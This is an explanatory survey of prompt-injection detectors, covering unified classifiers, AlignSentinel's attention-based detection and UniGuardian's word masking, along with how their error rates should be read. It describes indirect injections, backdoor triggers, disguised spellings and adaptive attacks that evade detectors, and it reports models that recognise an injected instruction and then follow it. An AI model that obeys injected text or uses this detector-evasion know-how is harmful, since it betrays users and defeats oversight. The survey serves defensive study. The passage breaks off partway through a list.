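# Unified classifiers and game-theoretic detection for prompt injection: how they work and what they miss

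## What prompt-injection detectors do and how their errors are counted

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instruction instead of the task its user or developer set. A prompt-injection detector is software that inspects the model's input or proposed actions and flags anything that looks like such an attack. Two kinds of detector have drawn particular interest. A unified classifier is meant to catch several kinds of attack with a single model or test. A game-theoretic detector is one that its developers design or train as a player in a contest against an attacker. Developers of both often report error rates close to zero, which are easy to misread without knowing how the errors were counted.

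An assistant that summarises web pages gives a model the developer's instruction and the fetched page as one piece of text. If the page's owner adds a sentence telling the assistant to send readers to a certain site, and the model follows it, the summary will contain the attacker's link. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to define its terms. Summarising is the target task, and promoting the link is the injected task. The page is a contaminated input with the added sentence and a clean input without it. The model that writes the summary is the backend model. Given the backend model *f*, the instruction *s* and the page *x*, the developer expects *f*(*s*, *x*) to be a summary of *x*. The attacker replaces *x* with a contaminated page *x*′, chosen so that *f*(*s*, *x*′) carries out the injected task, and doesn't need to change *f* or *s*.

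Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that the model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text). SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it by fixing in advance which part of a query is data, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix.

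The attack on the summariser is an indirect injection, because the instruction arrives in outside content. In a direct injection, the user types it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, divides the model's input into a system prompt, a user message and data segments such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. Direct injection goes into the user message and indirect injection into a data segment. In the vendor documents it summarises, a user's message ranks below the developer's prompt but still carries some authority, while a retrieved page carries none. An instruction to the assistant in a web page is therefore suspect from the start, but users are supposed to give instructions, so a detector of direct injection has to work out which instructions exceed the user's authority.

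### Jailbreaks and adversarial examples

A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its method, which is to override the instructions of an application or a user with attacker text. An attacker who gets a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection without breaking a safety rule. Getting a model with no developer prompt to produce forbidden content is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there was no instruction to override. Many attacks are both. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), instead classifies jailbreaks under attacks by the system's primary user.

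This choice of definition changes the error counts. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) treat ordinary chatbot conversation as free of injection, reasoning that users are unlikely to attack themselves. Flagging a rude or rule-breaking chat message therefore counts as a false positive. Under a definition that includes jailbreaks, the same flag could be correct.

Adversarial examples are also related to prompt injection, but as Liu and colleagues use the term, they corrupt only the answer and leave the task unchanged. For example, a spammer might edit a post until a spam filter passes it, but the filter's task is still to detect spam. NIST's glossary defines the term more broadly, as any modified input that induces misclassification or misbehaviour, which would include many injections. The distinction is less clear when the injected task is the same as the target task.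 An attacker who wants a spam filter to answer "not spam" may not need to inject an instruction, and Liu and colleagues report that their detector does worse in such cases.

### Where a detector sits

The most common place for a detector is in front of the model. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, describes the standard arrangement, in which the detector reads one string, computes a score, and either blocks the string or forwards it unchanged. The detector keeps no memory between requests and receives no information about what the model does next.

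An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools, offers more places to check for injection. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent receives its prompts, may retrieve documents and reason about a plan, proposes a tool call, and gets the tool's result back as new context for the next round. A detector can read these results, through which hostile emails and web pages enter. Another kind of check can test whether each proposed action serves the user's request. Of the 41 defence papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 11 describe filters that look for injected text, 16 describe controls on the agent's actions, and a few others describe methods that read the backend model's internal activity.

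Each position has a weakness. A filter on text can only predict what the text will lead the agent to do. A check on actions can detect that an agent is about to email a stranger, but it misses the poisoned web summary because that attack produces a bad sentence in the output without any suspicious tool call.

The difficulty of detection also depends on who runs the detector. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer who screens the application's own queries from a model provider who screens everybody's. The provider's task is harder because its traffic includes an enormous volume of ordinary chat that the detector must not flag.

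Detecting an attack differs from making the backend model resist it. Liu and colleagues use "prevention" for the second approach, in which the model should still perform the target task when the input is contaminated, either because its developer trained it to or because the application marks off or rewrites the data. A detector only sorts inputs into contaminated and clean and leaves the backend model unchanged, so it can go in front of a model that its owner cannot retrain. Some detectors rely on a model that fails to resist injections. Known-answer detection, for example, gives a model a small task with a secret answer alongside the suspect text, and flags the text if the model does not return the answer. A model that recognises an attack may also fail to resist it. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, had 13 models summarise web pages containing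 real injections, and in six cases a model pointed out the malicious instruction and then followed it.

### Counting the errors

A detector's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of contaminated inputs that it misses. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is one minus the FNR. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are contaminated. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high.

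Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, so recall is hard to interpret without the false positive rate (FPR) at the same threshold. Jacob and colleagues ran PromptGuard, a small detector from Meta, at three thresholds on their benchmark. At the default of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of clean inputs. At 0.999 the figures were 17.0% and 1.8%, and at 0.99988 they were 12.8% and 1.0%.

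The ROC curve plots recall against FPR over all thresholds. The area under it, ROC-AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. ROC-AUC is a popular summary but a poor one for this purpose, because most of the area comes from false positive rates that no operator would accept. On the same benchmark, PromptGuard had a higher AUC than another detector, InjecGuard (0.874 versus 0.765), but caught fewer attacks at an FPR of 1% (12.8% versus 20.4%).

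How low the FPR must be depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 1,000,000 inputs arrive and 100 of them are attacks. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% FPR catches 95 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean inputs, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 95 out of 10,094, so under 1% of its alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the FPR would have to fall to about one in 10,500. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

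On a balanced test set of 100 attacks and 100 clean inputs, the same detector would raise one false alarm and have an F1 of 0.97. On the stream of a million, its F1 is about 0.02, solely because the mix of inputs is different.

These are not outlandish error rates for a good detector. The strongest version of the PromptShield detector, which Jacob and colleagues built by further training a model of 8 billion parameters, has almost exactly the recall in the example at a 1% FPR. Here is what its measured rates would mean in that stream of a million inputs:

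| FPR | Recall | Attacks caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.5% | 87.8% | 88 | 5,000 | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |

In the bottom row, the detector misses more than half the attacks, yet more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. These rates may make the detector look slightly better than it is, because Jacob and colleagues chose the thresholds on the test data. They advise others to use separate data.

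The example's rate of one attack in 10,000 inputs is invented, but the rate on the open web has been measured. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. At that rate, fewer than one in a thousand of the example detector's alarms would be real. The count is a lower bound because the search relied on known phrasings and would miss injections worded differently. It also describes web pages in general, not the traffic of a system that someone has targeted. If one in ten emails reaching an assistant were an attack, the same detector's precision would be about 91%. An operator therefore needs to know the base rate to estimate a workload from a published FPR.

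Even together, recall and FPR describe a detector only on the data of one test, so a separate term, coverage, is needed for the range of attack kinds, input channels and settings in which it catches attacks at a tolerable FPR. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested Prompt-Guard-2, a successor to PromptGuard, at a fixed threshold that flagged 1% of clean standalone prompts. The larger of Prompt-Guard-2's two versions missed 1% of jailbreaks. It missed 69% of attacks in which an instruction inside a document changed the model's behaviour without any harmful wording, and it flagged 14.5% of the clean documents. Anyone claiming coverage has to specify the attacks, the channel and the rate of false alarms, including those from over-defence (flagging harmless text because it resembles an attack).

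### Evading the detector and succeeding against the model

An injection that gets past the detector may still fail on the backend model. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector lets it through, but they state that this does not imply the model will carry it out. The usual measure of whether it does is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts in which the protected system does what the attacker wanted. For a detector in front of a model, the ASR is the share of attacks the detector misses multiplied by the share of those missed attacks that work on the model.

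Biswas measured how often detectors miss injections and how often the missed injections succeed. The test ran 210 injections in documents against two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, with the detector as the only defence. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed 56% of the injections. On the 7B model, 44% of the missed injections succeeded, so about 25% of all attempts evaded the detector and succeeded. Across three detectors and both models, between 38% and 44% of the missed injections succeeded.

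The attacks that the detectors caught worked about as often as the ones they missed, within the margin of error, so the detectors were not especially good at catching the dangerous ones. The two stronger detectors missed between 53% and 68% of the injections that worked.

Attackers who are trying to evade a detector may produce a different pattern. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a public contest in which teams sent emails meant to make an email assistant call its sending tool. To succeed, a submission had to be retrieved by the assistant, escape detection, trigger the tool, and supply it with the right arguments. In the first phase, the assistant retrieved the attacker's email in 362,000 of 371,000 submissions, so most failures came at later stages. The emails that the detectors caught triggered the tool more often than the emails they missed. Disguising an instruction to fool the detector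 seems to have made it less effective on the model. Biswas's injections came from a fixed collection and had not been adapted to evade detection, which may be why they showed no such trade-off.

Success rates also depend heavily on the backend model and the task. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 injections they had found on the web against 13 models, presenting each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Plain text had the highest success rate, at 3.9%. The rate for raw server responses was 0.2%, but in about a quarter of those runs the model gave no usable answer, often because the input was too long, so those runs are not evidence of resistance. The only task was summarising, so the figures do not carry over to agents that can send money or delete files.

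*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) covers 14,560 agent runs with injected content. One scoring method counted 819 full successes (5.6%) and another counted 772 (5.3%). By the first method, hostile content reached the model in a further 21.6% of runs but did not achieve even part of the attacker's objective. Counting only evasions would have recorded those runs as failures of the defense. The two methods agreed much less about partial compliance, which the first found in 298 runs and the second in 1,060, so an attack success rate that includes partial successes depends heavily on the scoring method.

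## Developers' tests of one classifier for several kinds of attack

Developers who call a detector "unified" may mean three different things. The detector may cover several types of attack, usually injections and jailbreaks. It may cover several input channels, such as user messages, web pages and tool outputs. Or it may cover several mechanisms, the ways an attack works, such as a plain command, a role-play frame, disguised spelling or a hidden trigger. Success in one sense is little evidence of success in the others. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 accepts text from any channel and looks for both injections and jailbreaks, but it mainly recognises explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, which are only one mechanism. UniGuardian, which masks words to look for hidden triggers, tries instead to cover several mechanisms.

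Existing classifications of attacks often mix these senses. Damianakis and Psounis point out that in a 2024 scheme by Rossi and colleagues, the six classes of direct injection describe how the attacker builds the prompt, while the four classes of indirect injection mostly describe how the prompt reaches the model. Test results sorted by those classes would not show whether a detector can catch a role-play attack that arrives by email. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) separates these questions by classifying each injection along nine dimensions, including whether the source is trusted, whether the injection is hidden, whether it takes effect only under some condition, and whether it relates to the topic of the user's request. This is meant to let developers name the classes that a defence covers.

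### From text to verdict

Most unified detectors are trained text classifiers. Meta's Prompt Guard models are typical, and they work in four steps:

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number.
2. An encoder, a neural network that reads the whole text at once, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that depends on the tokens around it. The word "ignore" therefore gets one vector in advice about rust stains and another in a command to a chatbot.
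3. A final layer reads a vector that summarises the text and produces a number *z* for each label. The softmax formula turns these numbers into probabilities: *p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).
4. The application compares the probability of an attack with its threshold, then blocks the text or forwards it.

If *z* is 1 for "benign" and 3 for "malicious", the probability of an attack is 0.88, which raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

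To train the classifier, a developer gives the network labelled examples and adjusts it to reduce its loss, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. This calculation doesn't test what the text would make the backend model do. The network learns whatever separates the labels in the training examples, so if the attacks are mostly short commands and the clean texts mostly long articles, it may rely largely on length.

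Prompt Guard accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the segments in parallel. This raises the false positive rate for long documents. If each clean segment had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, a clean document of 20 segments would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of at least one false alarm. Segments of one document resemble each other, so the real rate would probably be lower, but it would still exceed the 1% that a test on short prompts would show. An instruction split across two segments may also look harmless in both.

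An older design that needs less compute separates the encoder from the classifier. A ready-made model turns the whole text into a single vector, called an embedding, and a conventional algorithm learns to classify the vectors. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, tried three embedding models with three such algorithms on 467,057 prompts, 23.5% of them malicious. The best combination was OpenAI embeddings of 1,536 numbers with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They report precision and recall of 0.867 and an AUC of 0.764.

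Those figures are inconsistent if 0.867 is the recall on attacks, because precision and recall that high would imply an AUC of at least 0.83 with this mix of prompts. Presumably Ayub and Majumdar averaged precision and recall over the malicious and benign classes, weighted by class size. A classifier that labeled every prompt benign would have a recall of 0.765 on that average.

Ayub and Majumdar pooled six public datasets and split the pool at random, using 80% for training and 20% for testing. One dataset supplied 97% of the prompts before they removed duplicates, so the test gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform on unfamiliar collections. They report that it beat four open-source encoder classifiers, but it had the advantage of training on the same collections that supplied the test.

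### Separate labels and merged labels

The first Prompt Guard labeled text as benign, injection or jailbreak. Its model card, Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024), defines a jailbreak as an explicit attempt to override the system prompt or the model's conditioning. It defines an injection as an instruction that looks out of place where it appears, such as a polite request on a web page that the assistant recommend one product above all others. Meta's "jailbreak" label therefore includes many direct injections.

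Separate labels for injections and jailbreaks let an application filter each channel differently. Meta recommends checking users' messages only for jailbreaks, since users are expected to give instructions, but checking web pages and other third-party text for both kinds of attack. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier gives a sentence a probability of 0.25 for benign, 0.65 for injection and 0.10 for jailbreak. The sentence passes in a user's message, where only the 0.10 counts, but fails on a web page, where the two attack probabilities add up to 0.75.

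The same sentence can be legitimate in one place and an attack in another. A shop owner may ask an assistant to write an advert that recommends her product above all others. On a web page that somebody else's assistant is summarising, the same words are an attempt to take over the summary. A classifier that receives only the words must give them the same score both times, so with a single attack label and a single threshold it gets one of the cases wrong. More training data can't fix this. If a fraction *q* of a sentence's occurrences are attacks, the lowest error rate any such classifier can achieve on it is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*.

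Meta tested this first version on data from the training collections and on data from elsewhere:

| Test data | Source | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Same datasets as training | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Injections | Same datasets as training | 99.5% | 0.8% |
| Jailbreaks in English | Outside dataset | 97.5% | 3.9% |
| Jailbreaks in several languages | Outside dataset, machine-translated | 91.5% | 5.3% |
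| Indirect injections (CyberSecEval) | Outside dataset | 71.4% | 1.0% |

The false positive rate for English jailbreaks was about ten times as high on outside data as on familiar data. For injections, the false positive rate hardly changed, but the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 28.6%. Meta warns that the near-perfect results don't reflect how the model will perform in a new application without further training.

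Prompt Guard 2 has only two labels, benign and malicious. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* defines a prompt as malicious if it explicitly attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not it is harmful or likely to work. Meta dropped the injection label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The change narrowed the target as well as merging the labels, although Meta's developer documentation, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, describes it as a simplification. A polite product recommendation on a web page, the standard example of an injection for the first version, falls outside the new definition.

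There is a good argument for merging the injection and jailbreak labels, because the boundary the classifier had to learn between them was partly arbitrary. Injected instructions often use jailbreaking techniques, and the first version was supposed to label those as jailbreaks. Merging also leaves operators with only one threshold to set. However, they can no longer apply a separate, stricter test to third-party text. They can still lower the threshold for web pages, but this is a poor substitute if the classifier has learned to treat inconspicuous instructions as benign.

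At the same time, Meta expanded the training data, made the tokenizer more resistant to inserted spaces and broken-up words, and added a term to the loss. The new term uses a quantity called energy, which is −log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) in the method that Meta adapted. Energy is strongly negative when the network gives some label a very large *z*. Penalising strongly negative energy on benign training prompts discourages the network from becoming extremely sure about the benign texts it has seen, which should reduce false alarms on unfamiliar ones.

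On Meta's own benchmark, at a false positive rate of 1%, recall rose from 21.2% for the first version of Prompt Guard to 97.5% for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model and 88.7% for the smaller one. AUC rose only slightly, from 0.987 to 0.998 for the larger model and 0.995 for the smaller. Meta attributes the improvement in recall to the new loss, but it didn't publish a test that separates the loss's effect from that of the new labels or other changes. The benchmark came from datasets that Meta had not used in training, which makes it a better test than a random split. However, it covered only direct jailbreaks, and outsiders cannot inspect it.

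Meta's evidence on indirect injection comes from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which simulated agents do office, banking and travel tasks and some tool outputs contain injections. At a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks, while the first Prompt Guard prevented 67.6%. Meta does not state whether its training data overlapped with AgentDojo. In an independent test at a 1% false positive rate, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of AgentDojo injections but only 10.4% of those in another benchmark, BIPIA.

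Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe the system that Meta runs in production to protect agents. To defend against indirect injection, the system pairs Prompt Guard 2, which they call a "universal jailbreak detector", with a separate model that audits the agent's reasoning for signs that an injection has changed its goal. They consider the auditor experimental, but report that it prevents indirect injections better than earlier approaches.

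Merging labels can also hide poor performance on one class. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) labelled 30,937 prompts as benign, jailbreak or prompt injection. Their classifier scores each word by how often it appears in the prompt and how rare it is in other prompts, then separates the labels with a linear boundary. The pipeline blocks both kinds of attack and was 93.4% accurate on a held-out part of the same corpus.

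Rao and colleagues count "benign" as the positive class, which reverses the usual meaning of their figures. The 96.5% specificity in their abstract is the share of attacks the classifier blocked. It also blocked 13.0% of the benign prompts, which most other developers would call its false positive rate. Injections make up only about a tenth of the attacks in the corpus. If the test set has the same proportions, the 3.5% of attacks that got through could include up to a third of all injections without changing the pooled figures.

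*Opir* (2026) is a family of safety classifiers that uses a detailed hierarchy of labels instead of a single attack label. Indirect injection has its own category, divided by channel into web pages, documents, emails, calendars, images and code repositories. These labels could help developers find channels that their training data covers poorly. They seem less necessary for detection itself, since an application normally has information about where a text came from and could pass it to the classifier.

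### Broader classifiers from 2026

Some recent developers have merged more labels. HiveTraceGuard-Pro (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) is a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, adapted to return one verdict, safe or unsafe. "Unsafe" covers injections, jailbreaks and ordinary harmful requests in Russian and English, including those with disguised spelling. Unlike an encoder with a separate final layer, the model generates its verdict as a single token, and the application uses whichever of the two verdicts scores higher.

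The training method addresses the risk that the classifier will learn to flag topics or odd spelling instead of attacks. Where possible, Oblakov and colleagues paired each harmful example with a harmless one from the same field, such as a harmful text about drugs with a harmless one about pharmacology. They also applied eight kinds of disguise to both harmful and harmless texts, so that a disguise alone would not predict the label.

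HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed four of 4,417 Russian injections, but at least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data. An overlap of 27.1% would not by itself explain the score, because even if all four misses came from the remaining texts, recall on them would be about 99.9%. However, the true overlap may be larger. When Oblakov and colleagues tested English versions of the same items, recall fell to 88%. Both sets contain only attacks, so neither can be used to measure the false positive rate.

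The developers also set aside a fourth test set before development began and ran the finished model on it once. The model caught all 22 prompt injections and 108 of 120 jailbreaks. This is a cleaner test, but with only 22 injections, the true miss rate for them could still be as high as about 15%. The set also contained 71 harmless assistant replies, many in the voice of a role-play character, and the model flagged 40 (56%). On the developers' earlier Russian test set, its false positive rate for replies was 4.3%. Across 19 groups of benchmarks, most of them public, the overall false positive rate was 26.8% and the false negative rate was 15.6%.

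A classifier can learn a disguise so narrowly that it misses a slight variation. An early version of the model missed 67.5% of harmful Russian requests typed as if on the wrong keyboard layout. Its training data included that disguise, but encoded a handful of letters differently from the test examples. After Oblakov and colleagues made the two match and rebalanced the training data, the model missed 12.5%, but it also flagged 26.2% of harmless requests in the same disguise, compared with 1.6% of undisguised ones. Over six rounds of added data and one change of training objective, reducing missed attacks in disguised text repeatedly increased false alarms on harmless disguised text, or the reverse.

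*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller detector of injections and jailbreaks, which has a larger gap between its results on familiar and outside tests. The detector averages the probabilities from three small networks, with 47 million parameters in all, and flags a text if the average is above 0.65. It had an F1 of 0.92 on 50 examples that a language model had written for the developers. The developers acknowledge that these examples may repeat publicly known attacks from the training data, and they had used the same 50 to compare successive versions of the detector.

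On 200 outside examples from JBB-Behaviors, GuardNet had an AUC of 0.747. AUC and F1 are different measures, so comparing this result with GuardNet's F1 on the developers' examples does not directly show how much performance dropped. One of its three component networks does have an F1 for both sets, which fell from 0.87 on the developers' examples to 0.67 on the outside ones. JBB-Behaviors consists of requests for harmful and harmless behaviour, so it tests jailbreak detection, and GuardNet's detection of injections remains untested on outside examples.

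Liu searched the published training data of PIGuard, a detector from 2025, and found 1,116 complete inputs from the BIPIA benchmark. At a false positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA and 2.1% of those in the AgentDojo benchmark. Training on an attack's wording did not ensure detection. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks in another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the 62 attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the ones it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs.

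### AlignSentinel: comparing a text with the task

Adding context to a classifier's input helps only if the classifier has learned to use it. Sheltron, a detector from 2026, takes as input special tokens that mark the role and source of each text. Its encoder also accepts a statement of the user's goal, though this use is undocumented. When Liu supplied the user's request this way, Sheltron's false positive rate on clean AgentDojo outputs rose from 10.6% to 26.0%.

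Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, built a detector around this comparison from the start. It examines a text *x* together with the instruction *s* that outranks it. For a user's message, *s* is the system prompt, and for a tool's output it is the user's request. The detector sorts *x* into three classes:

- A misaligned input contains an instruction that tries to override the task set by *s*.
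- An aligned input contains an instruction consistent with that task.
- A non-instruction input neither reinforces nor contradicts *s*.

Suppose a coding assistant's system prompt forbids infinite loops. A user's message asking for a function that tests for prime numbers is a non-instruction input in this sense, even though it is a request. The message becomes aligned if the user adds that the code must not loop forever, and misaligned if the user adds that infinite loops are fine. Only the misaligned message counts as an attack. A detector that treats any instruction in a tool's output as hostile would also flag a grammar checker for advising the active voice. The aligned class exists to prevent such false alarms.

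AlignSentinel uses a language model's attention weights rather than reading the words of *x* directly. These weights determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one, and the model computes them separately in many "heads" spread over many layers. For each token *i* in *x* and token *j* in *s*, AlignSentinel collects the weights from all *H* heads in all *L* layers into a vector *z*ᵢⱼ. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every pair yields 1,024 numbers, and a tool output of 200 tokens compared with a request of 50 tokens yields 10,000 pairs. Jia and colleagues observed that attention to *s* is lower for misaligned texts than for aligned and non-instruction texts.

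Texts vary in length, but the final classifier needs an input of fixed size, so AlignSentinel averages over the pairs in one of two ways. Avg-first averages the vectors *z*ᵢⱼ and passes the mean to a small neural network, which outputs a probability for each class. Enc-first passes each *z*ᵢⱼ through an encoding network *f*, then averages the encoded vectors *f*(*z*ᵢⱼ) and classifies the mean.

The order matters because averaging first can lose extreme values. Two pairs with attention weights of 0 and 1 have the same mean as two pairs with weights of 0.5. If *f* subtracts 0.5 from each weight and replaces negative results with zero before averaging, the means become 0.25 and 0, and the classifier can distinguish the two cases. Enc-first therefore has a better chance of detecting a short conflict inside a long, harmless text.

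Existing benchmarks contained few aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o write a new one. It covers eight domains, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. A direct test example adds to the user's message a rule that agrees or conflicts with the system prompt. An indirect one puts the instruction in a tool's output. The detectors were trained on eight agents per domain and tested on the other two. The test agents and prompts were new, but GPT-4o had written them to the same specifications as the training data.

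Within single domains, neither variant had an FPR or FNR above 1% with Qwen3-8B as the backend model. The table below uses the paper's averages for the same benchmark, which are slightly higher. The table also includes two outside benchmarks that the detectors were not trained on. IHEval tests conflicts between instructions of different rank. OpenPromptInjection, an earlier project that shares some developers with AlignSentinel, inserts one language task into the data for another.

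| Test with Qwen3-8B | Source | Avg-first FPR / FNR | Enc-first FPR / FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark, direct | Same as training | 0% / 1% | 0% / 1% |
| Own benchmark, indirect | Same as training | 2% / 4% | 1% / 2% |
| IHEval, direct | Outside | 8% / 14% | 3% / 4% |
| IHEval, indirect | Outside | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| OpenPromptInjection, indirect | Outside | 3% / 0% | 0% / 4–5% |

These are good results for outside data, especially for Enc-first, but they depend on the backend model. With Llama-3.1-8B, Avg-first flagged 15% of clean inputs in OpenPromptInjection and Enc-first flagged 6%. With Mistral-7B, Avg-first missed 16% of the direct conflicts in IHEval and Enc-first missed 10%. A 6% false positive rate would be far too high for most applications that screen every input. Because only 100 examples were sampled from OpenPromptInjection, the true rate could be a few per cent even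 where the measured rate was zero.

The comparison with other detectors needs more caution, because much of the gap between AlignSentinel and Prompt Guard 2 comes from different definitions of an attack. On AlignSentinel's benchmark, Prompt Guard 2 missed 95% to 100% of direct attacks, depending on the domain, and 70% to 100% of indirect ones. But Prompt Guard 2 looks for explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and the benchmark's attacks include cases without one, such as a user telling a coding assistant that infinite loops are acceptable.

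A fairer comparison is with a text classifier based on a method by Chen and colleagues, which Jia and colleagues trained on the same examples as AlignSentinel. This classifier saw only the user's message or the tool's output, never the higher-priority instruction. It still did very well on indirect injections, missing no attacks in five of the eight domains and at most 17% in the others, with an FPR of no more than 3%. Most of the benchmark's indirect injections must therefore be recognisable from their wording alone. On direct injections, it flagged up to 25% of clean inputs and missed 72% of attacks in one domain. The direct test is therefore better evidence that AlignSentinel's attention features help.

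The third class seems to matter less than those features. Jia and colleagues trained a two-class version of Avg-first, with misaligned as one class and everything else as the other. On indirect injections, its FPR was at most 4% and its FNR at most 3% in any domain, compared with at most 1% for both in the three-class version.

AlignSentinel is also limited by its need for a model's attention weights, which commercial services generally do not give their customers. A company that rents its backend model would have to run a second, open model just for detection, and Jia and colleagues did not test whether one model's attention weights can be used to detect attacks on another.

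Jia and colleagues tested the detector against an adaptive attacker with full access to it. An optimising algorithm altered injections from OpenPromptInjection over 50 steps to make the backend model give the attacker's answer and to lower the detector's confidence that the text was misaligned. The FNR rose from 0% to 5% with Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, and to 8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Without any defence, the altered injections also worked less often on the backend models than the originals. Their success rate fell from 48% to 20% on Qwen3-8B, with similar drops on the other two models. Jia and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which evading the detector weakens the attack.

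That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. Fifty steps is a short search, and the attacker gave evasion a fixed, low weight, so a longer search or a different balance might have found attacks that met both of the attacker's goals. The printed formula for the attacker's objective also has the detector's term the wrong way round, so minimising it would make the detector more confident that the text is an attack. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment used the formula as printed, the search was not optimising for evasion at all. The error rates before the attack match those of Avg-first, so the results don't show how Enc-first, the more accurate variant, would perform.

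## Detecting any hidden trigger by masking words

*UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) detects attacks without training or labelled attack examples. It hides a few words of a prompt at a time and measures how much the backend model's answer depends on them. Lin, Lao and colleagues apply this test to prompt injection, backdoors and adversarial text, which they group as "prompt trigger attacks". They argue that in each case the attacker inserts a trigger *t* into a prompt *x*, giving *x*ᵗ = *x* ⊕ *t*, and that the trigger makes the model's answer serve the attacker.

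A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, built one by stamping a small square on 600 images of handwritten digits and labelling them all as sevens. The model they trained on this data read 98.9% of ordinary digits correctly, but read 99.9% of digits with the square as sevens. In a language model, the trigger may be a rare word, a sentence structure, a date or a phrase in the system prompt. Such a model can reach its victim through a downloaded checkpoint or someone else's fine-tuning, according to *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026). A trained text classifier is unlikely to recognise the trigger, which can be a harmless word that only the attacker knows is special.

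The adversarial texts in Lin and colleagues' tests are film reviews and similar sentences with a hashtag or smiley added to reverse the model's judgement of their mood.

### Earlier detectors that disturb the input

STRIP blends an incoming image with several others and flags it if the model's predictions vary too little. A clean eight blended with other digits gets many different labels, while the model still classifies an eight with the square as a seven. This works only if the blending leaves the trigger intact.

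Masking relies on the opposite sign, a prediction that changes sharply when the trigger disappears. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) introduced MDP, a detector that masks random words in a text and compares the model's predictions with those for 16 clean examples per class. It flags the text if masking makes the comparison vary too much. On sentences from film reviews with five kinds of backdoor, MDP missed at most 4.8% of triggered texts and flagged at most 5.3% of clean ones. A version of STRIP adapted to text missed 72% to 89% of triggered texts.

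Another forerunner, ONION, deletes one word at a time and looks for a word whose removal makes the text much more predictable. It missed 7% to 33% of triggered texts in the same test. ONION suits triggers that stand out from their surroundings, such as nonsense words, but not fluent ones. Wen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.79 for ONION on a rare-word trigger and 0.23 on a trigger made of sentence structure, which is far worse than guessing.

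MDP worked with models that choose from a fixed set of labels. UniGuardian extends the idea to answers of any length and doesn't need MDP's clean reference examples.

### From masks to a suspicion score

UniGuardian scores a prompt in five steps:

1. The backend model answers the original prompt. Call the length of the answer *k* tokens.
2. UniGuardian makes *n* copies of the prompt and replaces *m* randomly chosen words in each copy with a mask token.
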